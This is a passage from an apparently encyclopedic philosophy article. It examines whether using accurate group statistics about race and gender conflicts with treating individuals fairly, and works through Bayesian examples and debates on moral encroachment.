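Participants used the base rate, but not as fully as their own figures required. Those figures implied a gap of 15.5 points between the man and the woman, while the actual gap was 8.4 points. Cao and colleagues instead emphasise how close the last two columns are.

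In a further experiment, participants judged a man who had spoken to air traffic control more likely to be a pilot than a woman who had done so, and the same participants later criticised person X for his answer about the doctor. Even those who gave X the lowest possible ratings had put the man's chance of being the pilot at about 92% and the woman's at 81%.

Some of this apparent hypocrisy may have another explanation. Up to two in five participants in the probability experiment believed that only doctors perform surgery. For anyone who believes that, "equally likely" is the right answer and person X is wrong. Cao and colleagues offer a different defence. Most people who say such things may be sexists and not statisticians, in which case participants were applying a base rate to person X as well. *Bayesian reasoning in the social domain* (Cao, 2019) quotes a participant who made nearly the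 same point in a comment, calling person X "a sexist or a statistician". This defence could justify a low opinion of his character, but not rating his statement as inaccurate, because a sexist can be right about how many doctors are men.

The condemnation was also selective. Participants were roughly neutral when person X said that a man who had carved up a pig was more likely to be a butcher than a woman who had done the same, although men make up a similar share of butchers and doctors. The researchers recruited all the participants online and did not preregister the studies. If the pattern is general, though, many people who reject a base rate in public still rely on it in private, so they keep the associations and lose only part of the accuracy.

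### What needs only arithmetic

Psychology experiments can measure how often people neglect base rates, but no replication could change how much accuracy they lose by doing so. If a statistic is true, and the rest of the evidence doesn't make it redundant, a person who ignores it will be less accurate on average. Someone who forgets that 85% of the jets are Vietnamese will put the chance of a Cambodian attacker at 80% when it is 41%.

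The two sides of the original dilemma are therefore not equally well supported. Ignoring the statistic certainly has a cost, while the evidence that learning it does harm is either disputed or about something else. Without the three effects, only the conflict between an association and the belief that it is mistaken remains. Gendler calls having such associations "implicit irrationality", but this is a philosophical judgement that experiments cannot settle. The visitor trembling on the glass walkway draws no false conclusion about the glass, and she is not obviously irrational.

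The ethical–epistemic retelling doesn't depend on any of these experiments. It needs a true and useful statistic, and a moral claim that using it wrongs someone. Part of the case about fairness is arithmetic because, as Cao explains, an imperfect test cannot treat two groups equally in every respect if their base rates differ. Suppose a medical test is as accurate as the pilot, giving the right result for 80% of people who have a disease and 80% of those who don't. In a group where half the people have the disease, 80% of positive results are correct, compared with only 41% in a group where 15% have it. To make positive results equally trustworthy in both groups while still detecting 80% of cases, doctors would have to cut the rate of false positives among healthy people in the second group from 20% to about 3.5%. Healthy people in the first group would then be nearly six times as likely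 as those in the second to be told they were ill.

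## Does careful use of the evidence already avoid the conflict?

The common version of the dilemma assumes that a person who sets aside a group difference will judge individuals less accurately. Several philosophers reply that in many of the usual examples she would lose little or no accuracy, because her other evidence should have settled the matter or because the statistic about the group would have misled her. These replies don't rely on a moral premise, so they should also persuade someone who cares only about accuracy.

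### The suit and the uniform

According to Franklin, every attendant at the Cosmos Club wore a uniform, while he was wearing a suit. The odds that made the woman's guess look reasonable were based only on his being a black man, but she could also see his clothes.

An example with imaginary numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose 30 black attendants and 3 black members are in the building. The probability that a black man there is an attendant is 30 in 33, or 91%. Suppose also that members never wear the uniform, and that an attendant is out of uniform one time in fifty, perhaps because his shift has just ended. On average, 0.6 of the attendants and all 3 members will be in ordinary clothes. The probability that a black man in ordinary clothes, such as a suit, is an attendant is therefore 0.6 in 3.6, or 17%.

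On these figures, the woman's guess would have been more likely right than wrong only if attendants were out of uniform more than one time in ten. She seems to have relied on the base rate and ignored the individuating evidence, which is the opposite of the mistake people make about the fighter plane. She also had evidence besides the suit. Philosophie.ch's *Don’t rush to judgment!* (2022) notes that Franklin belonged to many groups other than the one she noticed, including those defined by age and education. He was 80 that summer, and few cloakroom attendants are that old.

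So Franklin's case is a poor example of a conflict between accuracy and fairness, because a more accurate guess would also have spared him the insult. But this reply works only if guests and staff dress differently. In Basu's version they all wear tuxedos, so a tuxedo has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability that he is on the staff goes back up to 91%.

### When a stereotype comes to mind

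Madva argues that Gendler and Egan overlooked that a person can keep her knowledge of stereotypes and group differences while changing how readily it comes to mind, which psychologists call its accessibility. She could then remember a stereotype when she needs to recognise that an employer has rejected someone because of it, without thinking of it whenever she meets a member of the stereotyped group.

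Madva argues that this would not leave her worse off epistemically, because failing to think of a fact is a loss only if the fact bears on the question at hand. Nobody minds not knowing whether the number of oxygen atoms in a room is odd or even. A driver deciding which way to turn at a busy junction gains nothing by considering whether Pluto is a planet, and may be worse off for it.

Like Lassiter and Ballantyne, Madva thinks that a stereotype does harm only when it comes to mind. The studies that link knowing a stereotype to biased behaviour typically involve stereotypes that people have met so often that the slightest cue brings them to mind. If a tourist office in Montreal told a visitor that elderly people there drive exceptionally well, he might look for an older taxi driver for the next fifteen minutes, but the advice would soon stop affecting him.

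Madva's clearest example is a laboratory task in which people see someone holding either a gun or a phone and must quickly press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Many participants, including black participants, are more likely to shoot unarmed black people than unarmed white people. The person's race does not help participants identify the object, which is their task. In a 2010 experiment, participants showed less of this bias after forming the plan "If I see a gun, then I will shoot!" Such a plan ties a response to a cue, and Madva says it takes little effort to carry out once rehearsed. If so, people who use it also avoid the tiring self-control that Gendler counted as a drawback.

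It is doubtful that this works well outside the laboratory. Puddifoot notes that the effects of such techniques seem short-lived. Madva also relies on an experiment in which people who had just recalled being creative were slower to recognise stereotypical words after seeing a black face. Psychologists have often failed to replicate priming experiments of this general kind.

Even if the techniques worked perfectly, they would solve the problem only where the stereotype is irrelevant. Where it is relevant, Madva says people should think of it. At Basu's club, race is relevant to whether the man is on the staff, so Madva's advice gives Agnes no reason to avoid thinking of it.

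Madva doubts that there are many cases of this sort, and argues that the insurance experiment is not one of them. Participants read that fires or break-ins damaged 10% of houses each year in three mostly black towns, and fewer than 1% in three mostly white ones. Nobody told them to maximise the company's profit. Those who wanted equal premiums did not usually dispute the figures, and may have been working out how the company could avoid adding to an injustice. Madva suggests that a better test would be to tell everyone to maximise profit and check whether they still set the figures aside when race came up.

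The experiment is weak evidence about racial base rates for a simpler reason. Participants already had the damage rates for the towns, and nothing in the scenario suggests that race would improve on them as a predictor of damage. An insurer could therefore ignore race and still set accurate premiums. Those premiums would be higher in the black towns, which may be unjust, but the insurer would not have judged anyone's risk by race.

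In *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue*, Madva accepts that the pursuit of knowledge can conflict with morality, as when scientists learn something from experiments that make animals suffer unjustly. Madva claims only that implicit bias isn't a case of this conflict.

### How a stereotype changes the other evidence

Puddifoot argues that even an accurate stereotype can make people judge individuals less accurately, because it affects what they notice and remember. In a 1981 experiment, people watched a recording of a woman who wore glasses and drank beer. Those who thought she was a librarian were more likely to remember the glasses, and those who thought she was a waitress were more likely to remember the beer. In a 2007 experiment, people read about a bar fight and later recalled more aggressive acts by the main character if his name was Tyronne than if it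 was William, whether or not the acts had been in the story.

Stereotypes also affect how people interpret what they see. Participants in a 1976 experiment watched one person shove another. When a black person shoved a white one, 75% called it violent, but when a white person shoved a black one, only 17% did.

Puddifoot applies these findings to Timothy, who can see the gender of the applicants for his research post. If a woman has taken maternity leave and held a fellowship at a prestigious foreign institution, he may remember the leave and forget the fellowship. Farah, whose applications omit gender, lacks a statistic but gives both facts proper weight. Puddifoot concludes that Farah has probably made the better choice epistemically as well as ethically, as long as the applications contain enough information about the candidates.

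This is plausible because a moderate base rate often adds very little to good individuating evidence. Suppose 60% of candidates from one group are suitable for a post and 40% from another, and an unbiased reading of an application gives the right answer 80% of the time for either group. The reading has a likelihood ratio of 4, while the base rates give odds of only 3 to 2 for or against suitability, so the base rates never change the verdict on a candidate. A reader is right 80% of the time whether she ignores them or uses them perfectly. If knowing the candidate's group makes her careless enough to be right only 75% of the time, she does better not to know it.

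The fighter planes are different because 85% of them are Vietnamese. Someone who always answered "Vietnamese" would be right more often than the pilot, who is right 80% of the time. A base rate changes the verdict only when it outweighs the other evidence, but it should affect a person's confidence either way.

The experiments support Puddifoot less firmly than the arithmetic does. The shove experiment may not show any distortion, since participants who thought black people were more often violent, and were unsure about the shove, might have applied that base rate. A small difference in confidence could also have moved many participants from one answer to the other. The false memories of the bar fight are harder to defend, because the text described what happened. But Puddifoot allows in a later chapter, *Stereotypes, Epistemic Dilemmas and Epistemic Dispositions*, that people sometimes remember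 information better when it contradicts the stereotype.

The psychologist Lee Jussim drew a different lesson from the librarian experiment. People who knew the woman's job before watching the recording remembered 7% more about her than people who learned it afterwards, so the label seems to have helped them. Puddifoot replies that having fewer facts is often better than having more with a slant. This is probably right for a hiring panel, though it depends on how many facts the panel gains and how strong the slant is.

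Puddifoot recommends that people understand inequality but keep that knowledge from affecting their automatic judgements, for example by reading applications without names and then giving extra attention to candidates who may have faced obstacles. More time may also help. In a 1991 experiment, people who were hurried and distracted rated descriptions of male police officers' work more highly than descriptions of female officers' work, but the difference shrank when they could concentrate.

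By the later chapter, Puddifoot thinks a purely epistemic dilemma remains. People who apply an accurate stereotype are liable to misread and misremember individuals, while people who don't are liable to neglect base rates and tire themselves by suppressing the stereotype. Unlike Gendler's version, this one leaves out stereotype threat and the difficulty of recognising faces, and it counts the tiredness as a drawback of not stereotyping.

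### Accurate statistics in the wrong place

Jessie Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, distinguishes the accuracy of a statistical belief from its projectability, meaning how far people can legitimately extend it to cases they haven't observed. On Munton's account, anyone who believes a statistic also has some implicit idea of the circumstances in which it holds. If that idea is wrong, they will keep making mistakes even though the statistic is correct.

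The woman at the Cosmos Club may have known from long experience that nearly all the black men there were attendants. But Franklin was giving a dinner that evening. If he had brought ten black guests, the probability that a black man there was an attendant, before considering his clothes, would have fallen from 91% to 70%. Her estimate would still have been correct for an ordinary evening.

Timothy makes a less obvious error. He knows that most senior scientists are men, and treats this as a reason to expect more from the male applicants. Suppose 800 men and 200 women entered the field a generation ago, and one in ten of each became a senior scientist. Then 80 of the 100 senior scientists are men, even though men and women had the same chance of success. Timothy needs to know what share of each group succeeds, and he has confused this with the share of successful people who belong to each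 group.

Puddifoot's story also includes a glass ceiling, so women are in fact less likely to reach senior posts. That would be relevant if Timothy only wanted to predict who will hold those posts. But he could infer little from it about who is the better scientist, because a barrier that stops able women produces much the same record as a lack of ability would.

Marley's *Why Are Some Statistical Generalizations Epistemically Risky?* (2023) raises the more basic objection that statistics about marginalised groups are often unreliable. In one of Marley's examples, a shopkeeper has two suspects for a theft, one black and one white, and knows only a statistic that young black men are 70% more likely to shoplift. If shops watch black customers more closely, they will catch a larger share of the black customers who steal, and the figure will exaggerate the difference. Even if the figure is right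 and one of the two men is the thief, the probability that it was the black man is 63%, so a shopkeeper who accused him on that basis would be wrong more than a third of the time.

These are good reasons to distrust many of the statistics people cite, and they probably rule out a large share of everyday stereotyping. They do not affect the dilemma, which assumes that the statistic is true and applies to the case.

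Munton has also defended neglecting some accurate base rates. In *Lost in (Modal) Space*, Munton (2023) argues that fitting one's beliefs to the evidence can help a person learn how the world is but make it harder for her to learn how it could be. The argument depends on people learning what is possible largely from experience. In a 2021 talk, *Base rate neglect in the service of modal knowledge*, Munton connected it with children's books and laws restricting gender stereotypes. A child whose picture books showed female engineers only as often as they appear in real workplaces might get an accurate impression of the profession but a poor idea of what women can do in it.

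This explains why a person who cares only about knowledge might want unrepresentative picture books. But the child still loses one kind of knowledge in gaining another, unless someone also tells her how many engineers are women. And the argument doesn't help Agnes much, because she wants to know what this man's job is, not what it could have been.

### Patients

Medicine is a hard test for the advice to ignore group differences, because the differences are often real and a mistake can injure the patient the doctor is trying to treat fairly. Puddifoot gives the example of high blood pressure, which affects 41% of black Americans and 27% of white Americans. She rejects removing patients' social groups from their files. What doctors regard as normal tends to reflect the majority, so patients from minorities would lose most if doctors did not know their social group. These are often the same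 patients who suffer most from stereotyping. Puddifoot also rejects Egan's suggestion that people should accept some inaccuracy for the sake of fairness, because a doctor who risked a wrong diagnosis to treat everyone alike would be negligent.

Yet the distortions that worry Puddifoot in hiring occur in medicine too. In a 2012 experiment, researchers showed doctors black or white faces too briefly for them to notice. After a black face, the doctors were quicker to recognise the names of diseases they associated with black patients. Some of these associations were accurate, such as sickle cell disease, but others were not, such as drug abuse, which a 2003 report found equally common among black and white Americans. Puddifoot thinks the useful associations are hard to separate from the harmful ones, because thinking of sickle cell disease may also bring to mind the stereotype that black patients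 are uncooperative.

She adds that doctors can count an accurate base rate twice. She compares this to a crime with three suspects, all of whom were wearing red jumpers. Learning that the criminal wore a red jumper should not make anyone more suspicious of one suspect than of the others, even if there is separate evidence against him. Similarly, suppose that 10% of patients from a poor district who have certain symptoms have lead poisoning, and the rest have another condition. A patient from the district also has headaches, which are equally common in both conditions, so the probability of lead poisoning should stay at 10%. If the doctor treats the headaches as four times as likely with lead poisoning as with the other condition, because she expects lead poisoning in a poor patient, she will put the probability at 31%.

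Puddifoot advises controlling such associations instead of trying to eliminate them, and giving doctors more time. She says it is an open empirical question how often a doctor would do better without knowing a patient's social group.

Gendler's own examples suggest a way to limit the damage. A doctor can measure blood pressure in a minute or two, and the reading then matters far more than the patient's race. A blood test can detect lead poisoning, but the doctor has to think of ordering one. The group statistic is most useful here for deciding which test to do, and the diagnosis can then rest mostly on the result. Asking about the age and condition of the patient's home might be better still, since poverty is only a rough sign of exposure to lead. Used this way, the statistic leads the doctor to look more closely at the individual, whereas the woman at the Cosmos Club treated hers as a reason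 not to do so.

### When there is little else to go on

Puddifoot concedes that when there is little evidence about the individual, a person may judge more accurately by relying on the group difference. In her figures, women made up 13% of people working in the sciences in Britain in 2014, so anyone who had to guess the gender of a randomly chosen scientist should have said "man". Puddifoot thinks such cases are rare. They may be rare in hiring, where panels have applications to read, but they are common among strangers, as when Jesse Jackson had only the sound of footsteps to judge by.

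Some philosophers hold that a bare statistic never justifies a belief about an individual, however high the probability. Philosophie.ch describes a version of this view on which the evidence must rule out every relevant alternative. A statistic about attendants cannot rule out that this man is a member, so on this view Agnes should not believe that he is on the staff. But she may still be 91% confident that he is, and that could be enough to hand him the ticket.

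People can often find out more before they judge. Agnes could watch the man for a minute, or take the ticket to the counter and avoid the question. When better evidence is this easy to get, relying on the statistic is careless, and there is little dilemma. But the pilot at twilight can't ask for a second look, and a doctor with a full waiting room can't order every test. In such cases, ignoring an accurate and applicable base rate still makes mistakes more likely, and no argument in Madva, Puddifoot or Munton changes that.

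Individuating evidence also doesn't always remove the difference between groups. Suppose the Cosmos Club also had 300 white members and 3 white attendants in the building that evening, with the same rule about uniforms. The probability that a white man in a suit was an attendant would be 0.02%, compared with 17% for a black man in a suit. A woman who reasoned perfectly would not have asked Franklin for her coat, but she would have thought him over 800 times as likely to be an attendant as a white man dressed the same way. If the club questioned anyone in a suit with more than a 10% chance of being an attendant, it would question all the black men in suits and none of the white ones, without making any mistake about the probabilities.

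## Can moral considerations change what it is rational to believe?

The black men whom the club questioned would have a complaint even though nobody had misjudged a probability. More careful reasoning about the evidence would not resolve this complaint, so some philosophers examine how moral and epistemic standards affect each other. Basu sets out the main positions. They differ over whether Agnes faces a real conflict between these standards when she decides whether the man near the coat check is on the staff and, if so, whether anything settles what she should do.

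### Living with the conflict

A dilemmist thinks the conflict is real and nothing resolves it, so Agnes ought to follow the statistics and also ought not to. Basu illustrates this with Ginny, who has promised to see one film with Fred and another with George, and has left both until the last night. She will regret whichever promise she breaks and want to make it up to the person she let down. The philosopher Bernard Williams took such regret as a sign that both obligations are real. Agnes's case is less convincing by that test, because it is hard to see what she would have to make up for, or to whom, if she ignored a statistic.

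Basu calls Gendler a classic defender of this position and says that dilemmas are easiest to recognise when both obligations are of the same kind, as Ginny's are. The choice Gendler ends with fits that description better than the retelling does, because both options are epistemic faults. But unlike Ginny, who caused her own dilemma by making two promises, people who grow up in an unequal society did not choose its statistics.

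A pluralist thinks that Agnes epistemically ought to do one thing and morally ought to do another, and that there is no further fact about what she ought to do overall. Basu objects that this leaves too much open. Someone who sees a child drowning may have a selfish reason to keep his clothes dry, but he simply ought to save her. Pluralism also doesn't help a person in the original dilemma, because both of her options are faults by the same standard.

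Other philosophers rank the standards. If moral considerations take priority, Agnes should ignore the statistics, and if epistemic ones do, she should follow them. Either ranking needs a justification, and Basu cites an argument by David Copp that none can be given. Morality can't be used to show that morality takes priority, because every standard takes priority when judged by its own criteria. Anyone who appeals to a further standard treats that one as supreme and must then justify it instead. The argument may prove too much, since it also casts doubt on the claim that one simply ought to save the child.

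### Three versions of moral encroachment

Basu answers that Agnes faces no conflict, because her evidence doesn't justify the belief. The idea comes from cases where a mistake would have practical consequences. A man with a pay cheque asks his wife on Friday whether the bank opens on Saturdays, and she says she thinks so. Her word seems good enough if he has plenty in his account, but not if a late deposit would mean overdraft fees, although his evidence is the same in both cases. Philosophers who accept this verdict hold that how bad a mistake would be affects how much evidence a belief needs. Basu extends the point to moral harm, and compares it to the higher standard of proof in criminal trials. On this view, a probability of 91% might justify a belief about tomorrow's weather but not the belief that a black man is on the staff.

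The philosopher Sarah Moss is among those who think the evidence must rule out every relevant alternative. As Gardiner describes her view in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, moral considerations help determine which alternatives are relevant. In one example, a consultant visits an office where almost all the women are administrative assistants, sees a woman in the corridor and concludes that she is one too. Moss thinks he has a moral duty to bear in mind that she may differ from the others. The statistic cannot rule that out, but seeing her name and job title on a door would.

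Bolinger (2018), in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, starts from what people do with their beliefs. She uses "accept" to mean taking a claim for granted, which involves no longer considering that it might be false, paying less attention to further evidence, and acting on it without more thought. Everyone has to accept many claims this way. For example, a shopper on the way home does not consider whether the shop has burned down. But accepting a claim about another person can expose that person to harm if the claim is false.

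On Bolinger's account, merely statistical evidence is enough to accept a claim only if being certain of it would not change what it is best to do. Suppose Agnes thinks the odds are ten to one that the man is on the staff. Handing him her ticket saves her a little trouble if he is, but insults him if he isn't. It is worth the risk only if the insult is less than ten times as bad as the trouble she would save. If the insult is worse than that, she should go to the counter, but if she were certain he was on the staff, she should hand him the ticket. Since certainty would change what she should do, she may not accept that he is on the staff.

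One such insult might not be ten times as bad as a short walk. Bolinger replies that the insult is one of many. Strangers repeatedly make the same mistake about the same men, which deprives the men of chances to be seen as people with authority, and someone who knows this has a stronger reason not to add to it. How bad a mistake is also depends on what happens next. If all attendants wore nameplates, Agnes could assume that the man was an attendant and walk towards him, since she would discover any mistake before she spoke.

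In another variation, Franklin dresses as an attendant for a Halloween party at a club where all the staff are white, and a woman hands him her ticket. She too has relied on a generalisation and believes something false. But Franklin chose the uniform knowing what people would take it to mean, so he has little to complain about.

Bolinger's account describes the harms in more detail than the other two, but it is unclear what it adds to ordinary decision-making. A woman who remained 91% confident and gave the insult its proper weight would also go to the counter. Bolinger answers that people with limited time can't reconsider everything, so it matters what they stop considering. This is persuasive, but it makes her view seem more like a rule for when to stop considering a question than a claim about what the evidence supports.

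### Gardiner's objections

Evidentialism is the view that only evidence determines whether a belief is justified. Gardiner defends it by arguing that moral encroachment leads to strange combinations of beliefs. Spencer, a waiter, has read that black diners tip less than white diners on average. Suppose for the sake of argument that this is good enough evidence for predictions about individuals. If moral considerations raise the standard of evidence only for unflattering predictions, Spencer may believe that each white diner will tip above average without believing that anyone will tip below it. A teacher who expected half the class to do better than average and had no view about the rest might be kind, but would not be very rational.

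A defender of encroachment could also require stronger evidence for predictions about white diners. But wrongly expecting a good tip from someone does him no obvious harm, so it isn't clear what would justify the stricter requirement.

Gardiner also objects that a person could lose her justification for a belief by gaining evidence for it. Suppose a man's clothes and behaviour suggest to an onlooker that he belongs to a drug-selling gang. She then learns that all the gang's members are Asian, as he is. If few Asian people live in the area, this makes it more likely that he is a member. But her belief now depends partly on his race, so on some versions of encroachment it needs more support than before. This objection seems easier to answer. If the clothes and behaviour were enough before, they are still enough, and she can base her belief on them alone.

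Basu also worries that if beliefs about black men always need extra evidence, people will be on their guard when thinking about black men and at ease when thinking about white men, which is itself unequal treatment. She replies that moral considerations may sometimes reduce the evidence needed, for example for believing the testimony of women and victims of sexual assault, whom hearers too often disbelieve. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* discusses racial generalisations for which high moral stakes seem to make a belief easier to justify. But someone who believes an accuser usually also believes that another person committed a crime, and a mistake would wrong that person. Basu admits that it is hard to say when moral considerations should increase the evidence needed and when they should reduce it, and that people might manipulate this standard.

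### Is there always an ordinary mistake?

Gardiner also thinks encroachment is unnecessary, because the beliefs in these examples are faulty by ordinary standards. Some of them ignore other evidence, such as Franklin's suit. They are also stronger than a statistic can justify. If 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, it is reasonable to believe that the dead bird was probably yellow, but not to believe outright that it was. The consultant makes the same mistake about the woman in the corridor, and it would be a mistake even if nothing moral were at stake.

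The law offers some support for this. In Bolinger's version of the bus case, it seems wrong to hold the Blue Bus Company liable merely because it runs 90% of the town's buses. Yet if it ran only half of them, a witness who is right 80% of the time and says the bus was blue would seem to be enough to hold it liable. Relying on the witness leaves a greater chance of error, so the objection to the statistic can't simply be that the probability is too low.

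Someone who believes only that the woman is probably an assistant avoids this fault. Gardiner says the moral character of such a belief depends on what else the person thinks. In her example, Joan sees four young men in a Baltimore alley apparently exchanging money for packages, and concludes that they are probably selling drugs. Joan might think they are ruining the neighbourhood, or reflect on the poverty that leads people into the trade, or feel relieved because she wants to buy drugs. Gardiner concludes that no justified belief based on demographic information reveals a moral flaw in the believer, because whenever a belief does reveal such a flaw, either the evidence is weaker than it looks or the believer is wrong to think badly of the trait.

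This works well for someone who thinks a woman is probably an assistant because he looks down on women. It is harder to apply to someone who thinks so because he accurately remembers an office where employers gave women only junior jobs. Sexism explains both beliefs, but in the second case the sexism is the employers'. Brinkerhoff (2025), in *Sexist Beliefs in a Sexist World*, examines what it means to say that sexism causes sexist beliefs, and connects the question with moral encroachment. If an unjust world can produce such a belief in someone who isn't prejudiced, Gardiner has to say either that the belief contains some other mistake or that nothing is wrong with it.

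There may be nothing wrong with it. Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024), in *Morality Does Not Encroach*, imagine the Universe Club, where most people from a marginalised ethnic group are staff because of discrimination. Sally, a union organiser from the same group, sees Jim, assumes he is on the staff, and introduces herself, hoping to promote a union. Jim is actually a member and an eminent scholar. Sally has used the same kind of statistic as the woman at the Cosmos Club and made the same mistake, but it is far from clear that she has wronged him. Much of the wrong in Franklin's case therefore seems to lie in the order to fetch a coat, though Jim might still be tired of being taken for staff.

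*Are Stereotypers Wronged When Stereotyped?* (Lippert-Rasmussen 2026) raises another hard case for the idea that a belief can wrong someone. Suppose Franklin had expected the woman to take him for an attendant because so many white people had done so. His expectation would also have been an unflattering guess about an individual based on her race, but few people would say that he owed her more evidence. Perhaps people who stereotype others lose a right that everyone else has, or perhaps a well-supported belief wrongs someone only when it adds to an existing injustice. Such beliefs may also never wrong anyone by themselves.

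### Why a rule about belief may leave credences alone

Bolinger allows that Agnes can be 91% confident that the man is on the staff even if she refuses to believe it. Bolinger doubts that race is often the right reference class, but thinks that when it is, a statistic can justify high credence without justifying acceptance. A person with high credence can still look for evidence and consider that she may be wrong, so she has not closed the question.

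A higher bar for belief removes the dilemma only if a credence can't wrong someone. In that case, Agnes can have an accurate credence and treat the man properly. But the reasons for thinking that beliefs wrong people seem to apply to credences as well. Gardiner points out that if it hurts to learn that someone believes you shoplifted, it also hurts to learn that they believe you probably did. If a credence of 91% wrongs the man, the dilemma remains.

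Goodsell and Hawthorne argue that any significant moral encroachment would have to affect credences too, but that even a small effect on them is hard to reconcile with basic rules such as probabilistic coherence, the requirement that credences obey the laws of probability. Suppose Agnes knows that exactly 30 of the 33 black men in the building are attendants. Her credences that each man is an attendant must then add up to 30. If she lowered each one to 50% to be fair, they would add up to only 16.5. To stay coherent, she can lower her credence about one man only by raising it about others.

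### Mary and the imagined women

Babic and Johnson King (2019), in *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, try to bring moral costs into credences without breaking these rules. In their example, someone reads about a well-conducted survey of 500 women and 500 men who work at universities. Of the women, 150 are faculty and 350 are administrative assistants, and for the men the figures are reversed. Later she meets a new neighbour, Mary, who is about to start work at the local university and doesn't say what her job is. According to Babic and Johnson King, rationality doesn't require her to have the seemingly obvious credence of 30% that Mary is faculty, or even to think Mary is more likely to be an assistant.

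Their argument depends on the reader's prior, meaning the credences she had before she saw the evidence. She doesn't know what share of all women working at universities are faculty, so she spreads her credence over the possible shares. Her credence about Mary is the average of those shares, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Many priors of this sort (statisticians call them beta distributions) are equivalent to having already met a certain number of women in each job. When she reads the survey, she adds the real women to the imagined ones:

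credence that Mary is faculty = (imagined faculty + 150) ÷ (all imagined women + 500)

A uniform prior, which treats every share as equally likely, has the same effect as adding one imagined faculty member and one imagined assistant to the survey. It gives an estimate of 151/502, or about 30%. Babic and Johnson King describe another reader whose prior amounts to adding 300 imagined faculty and 100 imagined assistants, which gives 450/900, or one half. To reach one half, any prior of this kind must add 200 more faculty than assistants, because the survey has 200 more assistants than faculty.

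Moral considerations affect the reader's choice of prior. Babic and Johnson King compare her to a weather forecaster, who has good reason to worry more about missing a tornado than about raising a false alarm, partly because other people may be harmed if a warning is not given or not heeded. If the reader likewise thinks it worse to underestimate a professor than to overestimate an assistant, she will regard a low credence that Mary is faculty as riskier than a high one. Before she has any evidence, the least risky credence is the one that would receive the same penalty for inaccuracy whether or not Mary is faculty. For someone who thinks the two errors equally bad, that is 50%. For the reader in the example it is 70%, so she should choose a prior with an average of 70%.

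The prior of 300 and 100 averages 75%. A prior that averages exactly 70% and still ends at one half would need 350 imagined faculty and 150 imagined assistants. These are the survey's numbers reversed, so the reader has to begin as if she had already seen an equally large survey with the opposite finding.

Her attitude to risk doesn't explain why she should, because it determines the average of her prior but not the number of imagined women. That number determines how far the survey moves her. Seven imagined faculty and three imagined assistants also average 70%, but with that prior her credence would drop to 31%. Conversely, someone who thought both errors equally bad could begin with 5,000 imagined women in each job and would end at 49%. The reader stays at one half mainly because she imagines so many women, and Babic and Johnson King don't explain why concern for Mary should make her imagine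 so many.

### Larger surveys

The size of the survey also matters. The table shows how the two priors change after surveys of different sizes if 30% of the women in each are faculty.

| Women surveyed | Credence from the uniform prior | Credence from 300 imagined faculty and 100 assistants |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.8% | 70.0% |
| 500 | 30.1% | 50.0% |
| 5,000 | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| 50,000 | 30.0% | 30.4% |

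Babic and Johnson King accept this. They say that for every permissible attitude to risk, enough evidence would make a person think the unwelcome conclusion more likely than not, and that the morally better person only takes longer to reach it. They also doubt that people should resist that conclusion forever. Someone who refused to expect any woman to be an assistant would imply that being one was bad, and might overlook the obstacles that women face. They assume that the morally best amount of reluctance is always rationally permissible. This is a large assumption, because statistics on crime or employment often cover many thousands of people and leave little room for reluctance.

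Another difficulty is that, in this model, the reader's credence that Mary is faculty is also her estimate of the share of women at universities who are faculty. If she gives Mary an even chance, she expects half of those women to be faculty, and so underestimates the inequality. Babic and Johnson King also say that people may have a moral duty to accept statistics from good studies, since nobody can fight an injustice without knowing about it. But someone who accepts that 30% of the women are faculty, and knows nothing else relevant about Mary, is committed to a 30% credence that Mary is. Gardiner similarly argues that part of the injustice in imprisonment is that a particular black person is more likely to be imprisoned, and that people can't acknowledge this while refusing to apply the statistic to individuals.

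Babic and Johnson King grant that a credence must match the known rate if the person belongs to the group in which the rate was measured and nothing distinguishes her from the other members. They reply that something nearly always distinguishes the people we meet. That is true, but it doesn't justify lowering credences for everyone in the group. If evidence makes some members less likely to fit the statistic, others must be more likely to fit it, as with the 33 men in Agnes's club.

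Their reply shows that a person can obey the laws of probability, revise her credences properly and still be slow to draw an unflattering conclusion. If rationality requires no more than that, they have answered Gendler's remark about being both rational and equitable, at least where the evidence is limited. But they have not shown that she can be fair without losing accuracy, so the ethical–epistemic retelling still holds. If the survey is representative, about 30 of every 100 women the reader meets in Mary's position will be faculty, while she expects 50. The Brier score, a standard measure of inaccuracy, squares the gap between a credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Her average score would be 0.25, compared with 0.21 for someone whose credence was 30%.

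A similar idea could apply to outright belief. In *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, Quanbeck and Worsnip propose a rival to encroachment that is based on permissivism, the view that the same evidence can allow more than one attitude. On such a view, the evidence might allow Agnes either to believe that the man is on the staff or to suspend judgement, and moral considerations could give her a reason to suspend judgement without changing what the evidence allows. This is simpler than changing how much evidence belief requires, but it helps only where the evidence allows both attitudes.

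### What the argument is good for

In *(How) Should We Tell Implicit Bias Stories?*, Saul (2018) judges discussions of bias partly by whether they help people act against injustice, so she faults Gendler's paper for presenting a problem without a solution. She prefers Madva's reply, which gives people something to do, partly because she worries that Gendler's paper supports the picture of anti-racists as irrational.

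This criticizes how Gendler presents the dilemma, which could be real even if talking about it did harm. The effects of talking about it are also hard to predict. Saul acknowledges that Gendler's paper drew more philosophers into work on race and prompted the replies that Saul prefers. Moral encroachment may not be politically safer either. Gardiner remarks that racists would be delighted to hear that their opponents don't weigh evidence about individuals impartially. Defenders of encroachment would say that they do weigh it impartially and only ask for more of it, but a hostile audience may not care about the difference.

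Saul also suggests treating the dilemma as a reason for collective action and asking what would have to change for it to disappear. This doesn't help Agnes when she wants her coat, but for the club the answer is fairly clear. If the same proportion of black and white men in the building were attendants, a man's race would not be evidence about his job, and Agnes could ignore it without becoming less accurate.

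## Can it be unjust to distrust a speaker on a true generalisation?

At Basu's club, the statistics support a guess about a stranger's job, but they are poor grounds for disbelieving what he says about it. Suppose Agnes asks the man in the tuxedo whether he is on the staff, and he answers that he is a member. Before he speaks, the odds are 10 to 1 that he is on the staff. If every member would give this answer and only one attendant in a hundred would, the answer has a likelihood ratio of 100, and the probability that he is a member rises from 9% to 91%. To still think he was probably an attendant, Agnes would have to suppose that more than one attendant in ten would lie to her, and the statistic about jobs gives her no reason to suppose that.

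Other generalisations do bear on whether to believe a speaker, because they concern how much a group's members know or how often they tell the truth. Some of these are true, and philosophers disagree about whether a hearer who relies on a true one can wrong the speaker. Much of the debate starts from Fricker's account of testimonial injustice.

### Marge Sherwood

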